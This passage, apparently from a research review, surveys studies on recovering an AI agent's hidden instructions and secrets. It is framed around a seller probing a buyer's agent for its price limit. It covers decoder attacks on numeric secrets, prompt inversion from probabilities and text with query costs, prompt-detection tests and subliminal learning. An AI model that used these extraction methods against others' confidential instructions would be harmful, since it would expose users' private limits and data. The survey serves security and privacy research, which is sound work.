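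Better evidence comes from contexts in which the researchers put other two-digit numbers next to the secret. Decoders recovered the secret 54% of the time from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 49% from GPT-5.4 and 38% from Opus, but they recovered the other numbers only about 1% of the time, the rate of blind guessing. If a model's output simply reflected whatever it had read, the decoders should have been able to recover any of the numbers. Opus wrote the secret between 2 and 11 times less often than the other numbers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it.

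When the context looked more like a real assistant's, with the secret as one line of a memory file among other personal details and numbers, recovery dropped to 3% for Opus and 1% for GPT-5.4 but stayed at 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets in the same setting, the decoders recovered 1.2% from Gemini and 0.3% from Opus. Both rates are far above the 0.01% expected by chance, but an observer's guess would still almost always be wrong.

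If suppression causes the leak, a stricter secrecy instruction could make it worse. Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder on replies given under their default instruction, then tested it, without retraining, on replies given under other wordings. The strictest was a long "confidentiality policy" that prohibited the model from stating, paraphrasing or encoding the value. The mildest were a single line ("Keep it private") and a memory file that described all its contents as confidential. The table shows the share of digits in a two-digit secret that the decoder named correctly. Guessing would give 10%.

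| Model | Long policy | Default | Single line | Memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30% | 23% | 24% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |

For the first four models, the long policy leaked the most and the memory file leaked little or nothing. A mismatch between the training and test instructions might explain some of the low figures, but it can't explain why the decoder did better under the long policy, which it had never seen, than under its training instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided its secret almost completely under every wording, so it leaked about equally under all of them.

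Each figure comes from only ten secrets and one run. The table also shows weaker two-digit results than the main test. In the best case of the main test, the decoder recovered 98.5% of Sonnet's digits. Here, under the same default instruction, a decoder that had not seen the test secrets in training recovered only 11%.

The usual advice could therefore backfire for the van buyer. The bargaining template quoted earlier contains a promise of secrecy to the agent but no order to guard the number, so most of these models would probably suppress the limit only weakly. A buyer who added several sentences about absolute secrecy could make the limit easier to recover. But no one has tested this on a price limit, which differs from a secret code because the agent has to use it to decide what to offer.

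Fairoze and colleagues suggest that leakage grows as models get better at following instructions. They measured leakage at four stages in the training of an open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think. The decoder reduced the uncertainty in a two-digit secret from 6.64 bits to 2.91 for the base model and 1.37 for the fully trained one, so the base model already leaked much of the secret and later training increased the leak. Their evidence from commercial models is weaker. Models that users rate more highly wrote less varied digits, but the correlation is no longer statistically significant if either of two models is left out.

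### Drifting towards a secret

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, ran a similar test on small models whose published weights let an observer calculate likelihoods exactly, without a decoder. They put a four-digit PIN in Qwen3-8B's system prompt, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. The observer compared candidate PINs using the Bayesian calculation from the previous section. It treated all 10,000 PINs as equally likely beforehand and gave each list equal weight regardless of length.

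With about 20 lists per PIN, this method identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly and placed 36 among its top five guesses. The researchers had discarded any list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit, so near-copies cannot explain the result. In a preliminary run with 12 PINs, the method found none from three lists per PIN and half from 20. When the model had to choose numbers from 1 to 10, it gave nearly the same list every time, and accuracy at identifying which of five system prompts had produced a list fell to chance.

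In this study, stricter instructions reduced the leak. With only an instruction not to reveal the PIN, a single list was enough to pick the right system prompt out of five 79% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. That fell to 60% when the instruction also told the model not to let the PIN affect its numbers, and to 44% when it warned of an audit for leakage.

This may not be a real conflict with the results from Fairoze and colleagues, because the instructions differed in content as well as strength. Bhardwaj and colleagues told the model to keep the password from influencing its answers, whereas the long policy mainly prohibited revealing the value. The models may also leak in opposite directions, some by favouring their secret and others by avoiding it. About 2% of Qwen's lists contained the PIN, at least ten times as many as would be expected if the numbers were chosen uniformly at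 random. One of the PINs was 1234, which a model might pick anyway, but the figure suggests that Qwen favoured its secret. A warning could weaken that tendency, but it could also make a model that already avoids its secret avoid it more.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word such as "violin" or "patience" and asked for a short story. A reader, usually the same model, then saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a given word in the context. Random guessing would be right half the time. The secret word never appeared in a story, but even when the models were told not to mention or hint at it, the reader chose correctly 78% of the time for Opus 4.6 and 79% for Llama 4, a model from Meta. One story written with "lighthouse" as the secret was about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

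The researchers then told the models to avoid any theme or image connected with the word. The reader's accuracy fell to 25% for Opus and 9% for GPT-5.4, far below chance, because the models wrote about subjects so unrelated to the secret that the other story seemed to match it better. A reader who knew about the instruction could reverse each choice and be right 75% of the time for Opus and 91% for GPT-5.4. The stricter instruction did protect the models when the reader had the harder task of naming the word without any options. With up to 20 guesses, the reader succeeded in only 2 of 210 cases, compared with 45 of 210 under the milder instruction.

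Short jokes leaked nothing because, like Qwen's numbers from 1 to 10, they varied too little. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Most models' five-paragraph essays also leaked little. An agent that negotiates over a van in brief, formulaic messages makes fewer choices that a secret could influence than one that writes stories, though Holtzman and West did not test negotiations.

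A model that avoids a topic still has to process the words that name it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could still recover a concept from a model's internal values after telling the model to suppress it, though less easily than when the model mentioned it openly. This is consistent with a secret remaining active and affecting the model's other choices, but it does not show which ones.

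Leaks of this kind may not be limited to text. According to *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks*, harmless queries recovered hidden information up to 80% of the time from models that process both images and text, and success rose with the number of queries. Fairoze and colleagues collected their main data in April 2026, and xAI retired both Grok models in May. No one appears to have repeated their test on newer commercial models.

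### What the preparation costs

The estimation phase needs thousands of queries, but the observer pays for them only once per model. For two-digit secrets, the decoders stopped improving after 200 to 400 training secrets. At ten replies each, that is at most 4,000 queries, which Fairoze and colleagues priced at about $25 for GPT-5.4, $54 for Opus 4.6 and $209 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini costs more because it produces long hidden reasoning before each answer, which the customer also pays for. These prices cover one prompt, and an observer who had to try all 18 prompts to find the best one would pay several times as much.

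The adaptive attack on four-digit secrets took 200,000 queries, which cost about $5,000 for Opus and $11,400 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Additional training data did not improve the decoders for GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast, so a larger budget would not have helped against those models.

A price limit in round hundreds would be cheaper to prepare for than a random four-digit code, because it has far fewer plausible values. Even so, someone selling one van would be unlikely to spend $5,000 to learn a number that was worth $333 to him in the earlier example. For a dealer who negotiates with 1,000 buyers whose agents all run on the same model, the $5,000 would come to $5 per buyer.

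## Experiments that recover hidden instructions from a model's outputs

The decoders in the previous section answer a narrow question about a secret whose form the observer already knows. An observer who knows nothing about the counterpart's instructions would want the whole text, and several groups have built systems they call inverters to reconstruct it. Most inverters are language models trained on pairs of known prompts and the target model's responses. Given the output for a hidden prompt, the inverter writes its best guess at that prompt.

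Researchers score these guesses in two main ways. Exact recovery counts only guesses that match the hidden prompt token for token. Token F1 gives partial credit by combining the share of the guess's tokens that appear in the prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that appear in the guess.

### From next-token probabilities

Morris and colleagues built the first inverter that works from a model's probabilities. They ran 2.33 million prompts through Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, and recorded the probability of each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary as the first token of the reply. From these probabilities alone, their inverter recovered 27% of held-out prompts exactly. It recovered 23% from the chat version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions.

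The held-out prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, which made the task easier. On coding requests and conversations from other sources, exact recovery from Llama-2 7B fell to 11% and 6% respectively. A simpler method was to ask that model to repeat its instructions. The best of 20 phrasings recovered 37% of prompts exactly, more than the inverter did. None of the phrasings recovered any prompt exactly from the chat model, so inversion is more useful against models that have learnt not to repeat their instructions.

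A list of probabilities for the whole vocabulary is bulky and expensive to obtain, so Morris and colleagues used only the one for the first token. Nazir and colleagues showed that such lists can shrink a great deal without losing information. Before each token, a model computes a hidden state h, a list of D numbers, where D is typically a few thousand. It then calculates a score for every token i by multiplying h by a fixed list of weights wᵢ, and turns the scores into probabilities:

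pᵢ = exp(wᵢ · h) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(wⱼ · h) over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels out when two tokens are compared:

log pᵢ − log pₖ = (wᵢ − wₖ) · h

Each comparison is a linear equation in the D unknown numbers of h. D independent equations determine h, and h determines all the other probabilities, so D + 1 well-chosen probabilities contain as much information as the full list. An observer without the weights cannot solve for h, but an inverter can learn to use the D differences directly, because they are h multiplied by an unknown fixed matrix. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces 100,277 probabilities to about 4,600.

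The smaller lists allowed Nazir and colleagues to use the probabilities at many steps of the reply, which accounted for most of their improvement. On coding requests to Llama 2 Chat, their inverter, PILS, recovered 3% of prompts exactly from the first step, 23% from 16 steps and 60% from 64. The best earlier method had recovered 17%, but it used only text, not probabilities, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Later steps help because replies tend to echo the prompt. In one example, the inverter could identify the word "afraid" in a prompt only after the reply had reached "fear".

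PILS did worse in other tests. It recovered 13% of conversation prompts from Llama 2 Chat, and 22% of coding requests and 5% of conversation prompts from the newer Llama 3 Instruct. The researchers suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training makes its prompts harder to recover. System prompts were even harder, with token F1 of 38% and 34% on two collections, compared with 93% for coding requests. The system prompt results are the most relevant to a bargaining agent's price limit.

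To use PILS, an observer also has to get the probabilities. According to Nazir and colleagues, OpenAI's interface in 2025 still let callers raise the probability of a chosen token and see the probability of the most likely token, which is enough for the binary search described earlier. Some providers had already stopped letting callers raise a token's probability, which blocks the attack, and others may have done so since. Even with the shorter lists, getting the probabilities for 32 steps of a reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo would take about 2.4 million queries.

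The seller could use these options against an online service that adds a hidden system prompt to his own requests, but not against the buyer's agent, whose settings he doesn't control.

### From text alone

An observer who cannot see a model's output probabilities can partly compensate by collecting many replies, since each reply is a sample from the distribution those probabilities describe. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained an inverter called output2prompt on 30,000 prompts with 64 replies to each. It recovered 21% of prompts to Llama-2 Chat exactly, close to the 23% that Morris and colleagues had achieved with probabilities. Using 256 replies instead of 64 made almost no difference. Morris and colleagues had recovered no prompts exactly from a single text reply.

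For system prompts, Zhang and colleagues obtained the 64 outputs with four harmless requests, such as "Give me 16 short sentences that best describe yourself." GPT-4o rated 99% of the recovered prompts as likely to produce outputs similar to those of the originals. But GPT-3.5 had generated all the training and test prompts from the same template, so the inverter could learn their common style. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots, the figure was 66%.

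*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* describes Inv²A, a method for recovering prompts that takes only text from the target model and interprets it using a copy of the target's weights. The researchers reasoned that a model which has learnt what replies follow from a prompt must also have learnt something about which prompts lead to a reply. Having the model write the prompt directly from its own reply worked badly, so they trained a small encoder to convert replies into vectors from which the unchanged model could write the prompt.

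Inv²A recovered an average of 10% of user prompts exactly from a single Llama-2 Chat reply, across eight collections, compared with 4% for output2prompt. With eight replies per system prompt, Inv²A recovered 2 of 500 exactly and output2prompt recovered none. An observer could use Inv²A only against agents that run on published weights, so it could not be used in the van sale.

Suhail and colleagues recover a prompt from a single reply, without access to the target model's weights. They had the target model generate text, reversed the order of the tokens, and trained a new model on the result, so that it predicts each token from those that follow it in the original. Given a reply, the new model reads it from end to beginning and then generates the prompt, last token first. On 100 prompts to a small chat model, Qwen3-0.6B, it reached a token F1 of 64%, while a version of output2prompt reached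 21%. Their figures for exact recovery are hard to interpret. For the base version of Qwen, they report 35% exact recovery but a token F1 of 33%. This is impossible if "exact" means that the whole prompt matches, because each exact match has an F1 of 100%, so the average F1 would be at least 35%.

### Searching for the prompt that best explains the replies

An inverter learns from other prompts and then guesses the hidden one. SALVE, Hu and colleagues' method, instead searches for a prompt under which a copy of the model would probably have given the observed replies. This experiment is the closest to the simulation described earlier, and it is also a practical test of their theorem about unlimited replies.

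SALVE's target was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with published weights. The data were number sequences the model had written while instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with 10,000 replies for each animal.

SALVE begins its search with a soft prompt, a set of adjustable vectors used in place of a written prompt. A model converts each token of its context into a vector before processing it. SALVE puts 128 vectors where the system prompt's vectors would go and changes them gradually to make the observed replies more probable. Vectors are easier to search than words because they can change by tiny amounts. The resulting vectors do not correspond to any readable text, though.

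To put the soft prompt into words, SALVE therefore asks the same model to repeat its system prompt while the vectors are in place. The answers are often informative, but sometimes the model only writes something generic such as "You are a helpful assistant". To filter these out, SALVE builds the prompt sentence by sentence. In each round it generates 64 candidates, tries each one as the system prompt, and measures how probable it makes 256 of the observed replies. It keeps the best four and extends them, for up to 12 rounds.

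Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times for each animal, and 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. LARGO, an earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words, succeeded in 17 of 20 runs. Seven methods without this step failed in all 140 runs. Some of these methods found gibberish strings that fitted the replies fairly well.

In one of the seven methods, GPT-5.4-mini read examples of the replies, proposed system prompts, and saw how well each one scored. It failed to find the original instruction, which only shifted the frequencies of ordinary-looking numbers, and proposed prompts such as one for a solver of number puzzles. When the hidden instruction was instead to use only the digits 6 and 7, a pattern visible in the text, GPT-5.4-mini worked it out in all five runs. These results don't show how well a reader would do without access to the model that wrote the replies,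 because the scores were computed from that model's weights.

The losses that Hu and colleagues report show how much evidence the numbers contain. The average loss of 0.410 with the true prompt compares with 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt. These losses are almost certainly per token. If they were per reply, the model would have to give a typical list of near-random numbers a probability of e^−0.41, or 66%. The difference of 0.106 means that each token multiplies the odds in favor of the true prompt by about e^0.106, or 1.11. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 from even odds takes

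ln 100 / 0.106 ≈ 43 tokens

That is roughly one list of ten three-digit numbers. The estimate is approximate because the researchers sampled the replies with settings that exclude unlikely tokens, but it suggests that an observer choosing between only these two prompts could identify the right one from one or two replies. SALVE used 10,000 replies because it started without candidate prompts, though it may not have needed that many.

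A seller would need far more text to tell whether a buyer's agent has a limit of $9,000 or $9,200, because that difference affects the agent's messages much less than a love of cats affects the numbers an agent generates.

### Gist, wording and exact strings

These methods recover the general meaning of a prompt much more reliably than its wording. SALVE's best prompt for the cat data correctly describes an assistant with "a profound love for cats", but it also calls the assistant knowledgeable, which the original prompt doesn't. SALVE's prompts had an average loss of 0.437, which closes about three quarters of the gap in loss between the default prompt and the true one.

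Inverters also make up or omit details. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on system prompts of about 200 tokens, and it wrote prompts of about that length however long the originals were. The recovered prompts averaged 173 tokens for originals averaging 108, and 204 tokens for originals averaging 433. In another of their examples, the hidden prompt suggested cleaning a pan by soaking it or scrubbing it with a dry towel, and the recovered version listed soaking twice.

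A recovered prompt can also be fluent but wrong about the main point. The best prompt that LARGO recovered from the owl data describes an assistant inspired by the elegance of cats. An observer without the original prompt would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

Some instructions can't be recovered from a model's outputs until something triggers them. Zhang and colleagues describe an assistant that acts as a historian until the user enters "CHANGE", and then becomes a futurist. Someone who never enters the word would recover only the historian instruction. Likewise, if the van buyer told her agent to go up to $9,500 for a van with a new gearbox, that instruction would probably stay hidden until the seller mentioned the gearbox.

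The usual scores are therefore a poor measure of how safe a price limit is. Suppose a seller recovered the instruction "Bargain politely for a used van and don't overpay." A judge assessing whether this would produce similar messages might well accept it, even though it doesn't contain the limit. Exact recovery would count a guess with the correct limit and one wrong word elsewhere as a failure. On system prompts, Inv²A scored 94% with the judge and 0.4% on exact recovery, and neither figure measures how often it got a particular name or number right.

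### Checking for a known prompt

Checking whether an agent uses a particular prompt is easier than reconstructing an unknown one. Agent vendors often give every customer the same instructions and change only a few details. A seller who had obtained such a template could check whether the buyer's agent uses it and, if so, would have much less to guess when simulating the agent.

*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes Prompt Detective, a test that Levin and colleagues developed to check whether a target system uses a known prompt. The observer puts the same questions to the target and to a copy of the model that has the known prompt, and collects several replies to each question from both. A separate program turns each reply into a vector that represents its meaning. The observer averages the vectors for each system and measures how similar the two averages are.

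Some difference will appear by chance even if the prompts are identical. To find out how much, the observer repeatedly shuffles the replies to each question between the two systems and measures the similarity again. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages as dissimilar as the real ones, the observer concludes that the prompts differ. Otherwise, there is not enough evidence of a difference, so the test can rule a prompt out but cannot prove that it is in use.

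Kröger and Barkett adapted the test to detect whether a company has secretly changed a chatbot's system prompt to promote an ideology. In one experiment, some of the prompts made the model believe in a particular conspiracy theory but told it not to mention this. The researchers asked the model only general political questions. The test correctly classified 98% to 100% of 100 prompt pairs on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy was 95% to 98% for prompts with a religious slant, and 100% on 50 pairs based on Grok 4's real system prompt.

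These prompts changed the model's whole outlook. Two copies of a bargaining template that differ only in the price limit would produce replies much closer in average meaning, so the test is better suited to identifying the template than the price limit.

A detected difference may also have nothing to do with the user's instructions. *AgentProv* (2026) examined tests that use a model's text to check which model a provider is running. One test compares replies character by character, and adding a system prompt of a single space made it report a different model in three of five cases. Of 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, 44% departed from the model's official prompt format, and some of these inserted hidden system prompts. If the buyer's agent doesn't write as the seller's simulation predicts, the seller may have guessed the buyer's instructions wrongly, or the buyer's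 provider may have added text or be running a different model.

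## Comparisons of observers with the same model and with a different one

In most of the experiments so far, the observer could query the counterpart's own model or had a copy of it. To find out how much that access helps, researchers have to give the same task to an observer who prepared on a different model and see how much worse the results are.

### Decoders trained on one model and used on another

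Fairoze and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each of eight models, using the answers that model gave while guarding a two-digit secret. They then applied each decoder to the answers of all eight models and scored it by how much uncertainty about the secret remained. Blind guessing leaves 6.64 bits.

On Claude Opus 4.6, a decoder trained on Opus left 4.2 bits of uncertainty about the secret, and one trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro left 4.9. The mismatched decoder removed 1.7 bits, about 70% of the 2.4 bits that the matched one removed. With b bits of uncertainty remaining, a decoder typically gave the true secret a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, which is 5.4% for the matched decoder and 3.3% for the mismatched one, compared with 1% for a blind guess.

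Five of the models, including Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed overlapping patterns of this kind. Suppression probably explains much of the overlap. If several models avoid the number they are keeping secret, a decoder trained on one of them learns to look for a missing number, which also works on the others. Decoding was about as accurate as blind guessing for Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. Decoders trained on the models that leaked most worked best on other models, and Fairoze and colleagues suggest that an observer who doesn't know which model is the target could train a decoder on several models at once.

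The 70% figure comes from one pair of models and one type of decoder. The best attack on Opus left only 2.06 bits, and the comparison doesn't show how well that attack would work after training on another model. The scores are also capped at the level of blind guessing, so a decoder that confidently named wrong secrets would score the same as one that guessed blindly. Even a matched decoder can be confidently wrong, as the one for GPT-5.4 nano was in the test of different secrecy instructions, where it left more than 10 bits.

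Transfer might be worse in ordinary conversation, where models leak through different features of their replies. In the test with real user requests and a one-digit secret, where chance is 10%, counting digits identified the secret 70% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 16% for Opus. Comparing the meaning of whole replies worked 63% of the time for Opus and 13% for Gemini. An observer prepared for one of these models would therefore look for the wrong clues in the other. Fairoze and colleagues did not test transfer on these requests.

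Even the matched decoders did not share weights with their targets. They were all small Qwen models, and "matched" means only that a decoder was trained on the target's answers, which any paying customer can collect. A seller whose agent ran on Gemini could buy a few thousand answers from Opus and train the same decoder as a seller whose agent ran on Opus. The observer's advantage here comes from being able to query the counterpart's model, whether or not the observer's own agent uses it.

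### Asking a model about itself

Using the same model could still give an agent an advantage if it could predict its counterpart by imagining what it would do in the same position. For example, the seller's agent might ask itself, "What would I offer next if my limit were $9,000?" This takes only one question, whereas simulation, which runs the model with that limit in its context, may take hundreds of runs.

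Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found that after training, the models they tested (now long out of date) could predict their own behavior better than other models could. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behavior, such as what the second character of its response to a prompt would be, or whether it would answer with an even number. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first model and tested both on new kinds of task.

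Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model was better at predicting itself than the other model was, so the advantage can't be due to one model being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. After further training changed GPT-4o's behavior, its predictions about itself matched the new behavior more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), although that training included no questions about itself.

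Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself internally, working out the start of its answer and then reading off the property in question before it writes anything. This could explain why self-prediction failed on longer outputs. The models predicted the sentiment of a movie review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, no better than if they had always given the most common answer. They also had no special insight into how they would respond to pressure. Llama correctly predicted whether a user's doubts would change its answer 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5% of the time. A bargaining agent's next message is several sentences long and responds to pressure, so predicting it is more like the tasks where self-prediction failed than those where it succeeded.

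Most of the later comparisons found no advantage. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could using the same amount of computation or less. They had four models write a sentence and judge whether their own sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after an instruction to write a crazy sentence and "low" after an instruction to write a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and neither the model itself nor the others did better than chance. This was a hard test, though. The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores for the next token, so the model may have had only the sentence to judge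 from.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked models how a change in the context would change the behavior, which is closer to what the seller wants to know. In one example, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such changes on themselves and on each other. In both cases, the model trained on the other's behavior did as well as the model trained on its own.

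Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model, made no better predictions when it had three kinds of tool for reading a target model's internal values than when it saw only the conversation. This suggests that, for an observer who has the counterpart's weights, inspecting the model is no substitute for running it with the changed context.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did find an advantage for a model's own explanations. They gave a model a case, such as a patient's symptoms, and asked for a yes-or-no diagnosis and an explanation. A second model then predicted the first model's diagnosis for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score was the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible. For models in the GPT-5 family, their own explanations scored 35.9%, while explanations from models in other families that had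 given the same diagnosis scored 31.7%.

A model's own explanations did better than an outsider's in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The outsiders' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Some of the difference may come from reasoning that the model wrote before answering, which the outsider did not see. But the Gemma 3 models write no such reasoning, and their own explanations still did better by 1.7 points.

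### What self-reports predict

If a model predicts its own behavior correctly, it may only know how AI assistants usually behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed a study to separate this general knowledge from self-knowledge. They gave 12 models nine tests, one of which measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Each test covered many situations, and the researchers checked how well various predictions matched the differences in behavior between those situations. In the table, a correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

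| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Its answers about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
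| The model's measured behavior in newly invented, similar situations | 0.14 |
| Other models' measured behavior in the same situations | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general. When the models had seen the test questions, their answers correlated with their own behavior at 0.27 and with other models' behavior at 0.25. Larger and newer models were not detectably better at predicting themselves.

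The one clear effect of the wording "you" was on tests of harmful behavior, where models that had only a description gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, but it sometimes did. If the seller's agent predicted how easily the buyer's agent would give in by estimating how easily it would give in itself, its prediction might likewise be too low.

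The last two rows of the table show that running a model in invented situations predicted its behavior much worse than observing other models in the real ones. For the seller, guessing the rest of the buyer's context correctly may therefore matter more than having the same model. Invented situations gave poor predictions on average but worked well on one of the nine tests, with a correlation of 0.56.

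The correlations behind the 0.53 average also vary widely. Other models' behavior predicted very well which subjects a model finds difficult, with a correlation of 0.83. It predicted poorly how a model would do on two tests of whether agents follow a policy during long tasks, with correlations of −0.09 and 0.38. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that as much as 97% of the reliable variation on such tests was specific to the model, compared with about 4% for the difficulty of subjects. These estimates depend on which models they compared. A bargaining agent also follows instructions through a long exchange, so running the right model may help the seller more than it would help someone predicting answers to exam questions.

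The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different things. Binder and colleagues trained their models and asked about short answers, which a model can compute in one pass through its network. Blandfort and Pawar mostly used models without extra training and asked about rates across many situations, which they argue no single pass contains. When they did train models on records of the models' own behavior, the training changed that behavior, so the models partly described how they used to behave. Mayne and colleagues asked models to explain a decision they had just made, with the case still in their context.

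There is also some evidence that models can detect their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. But even with perfect introspection, the seller's agent would learn only about its own context.

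None of these studies tested bargaining. Their results suggest that an agent that only asks itself what it would do gets a general forecast of how AI agents behave, which an agent running on a different model could make equally well. To benefit from the shared weights, the seller's agent would have to run simulations, which anyone with an account at the same provider could also do.

### Agents that train on each other's output

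An observer could also fine-tune a model on the counterpart's messages. The model might then pick up something about the counterpart that no reader would notice in the text. Cloud and colleagues described an effect of this kind in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

In a typical subliminal learning experiment, researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove any output that contains anything except numbers. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on the lists and ask for its favorite animal. The student names cats more often than before, though the lists contain neither the teacher's instruction nor any mention of a cat. Subliminal learning can therefore recover part of a hidden context. SALVE, the search method described in the previous section, used the same kind of data but expressed the hidden instruction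 in words.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between models that began training from different random weights, and concluded that the effect depends on a shared starting point. Their theoretical explanation is that if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction that agrees with the change that gave the teacher its preference. If the starting weights differ, the same change may not have the same effect.

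*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed that shared starting weights are not necessary for a preference to transfer. The experiments used small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which let the researchers vary one shared property at a time. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on filtered numbers that the teachers generated. Control students learned from the numbers of a model without the preference. The table gives the share of students that named the animal with a higher probability than every control student did, and how much those students gained over their matched controls. By chance, the share would rarely exceed 5%.

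| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither, but both are Pythia models of the same size | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

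Transfer occurs between different models, but it is usually much weaker than between copies of the same model. Among the Pythia models, shared starting weights mattered more than seeing the data in the same order. Among the OLMo models, a shared training corpus helped slightly more than shared starting weights. The experiments therefore don't show which kind of sharing matters most in general.

The advantage of using the same model disappeared when students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its numbers. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of the 30 the different teacher had more effect than a teacher built from the student's own model. These probabilities, which the seller in the van sale would not have, also include the probability that the teacher writes the animal's name, even where the text never mentions an animal.

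Ordinary prose may also carry traits between models better than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text. A student may not need the teacher's starting weights to pick up a preference from prose, because prose can convey it through meaning as well as statistical quirks.

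Researchers also dispute how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when all the weights were fine-tuned. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 9%.

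Tang and colleagues, however, did find transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-160M, so LoRA isn't essential. But their model has 160 million parameters and wasn't trained as a chat assistant, while the Qwen model has 7 billion and was. The effect may well be as fragile in ordinary assistants as Nief and colleagues report.

Even when a trait transfers, it may transfer imprecisely. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested teachers with preferences for particular colors, animals or cities, always with a student built from the same model. In 75% of 900 tests, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. If price limits transferred the same way, a student might show that a buyer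 was willing to pay a lot without revealing the exact limit.

The seller would also have far too little material. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples per teacher, all written under the same instruction, whereas the buyer's limit affects perhaps a dozen messages. A company that sells bargaining agents is more exposed. If it secretly told all its agents to close deals quickly, that instruction would influence thousands of conversations, and a rival's model trained on them could acquire the same tendency.

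## Tests on agents that exchange activations or caches

The van agents have so far exchanged only text. In some experimental systems, agents exchange internal values, such as activations or caches. Developers build these systems for agents that cooperate on a task, but the agents may have read files that belong to different people.

### Why agents pass caches

When a model reads a context, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer computes a third list, the query, and compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens. It then averages those tokens' values, giving the most weight to tokens whose keys best match the query. The KV cache stores the keys and values, which don't change as the text grows.

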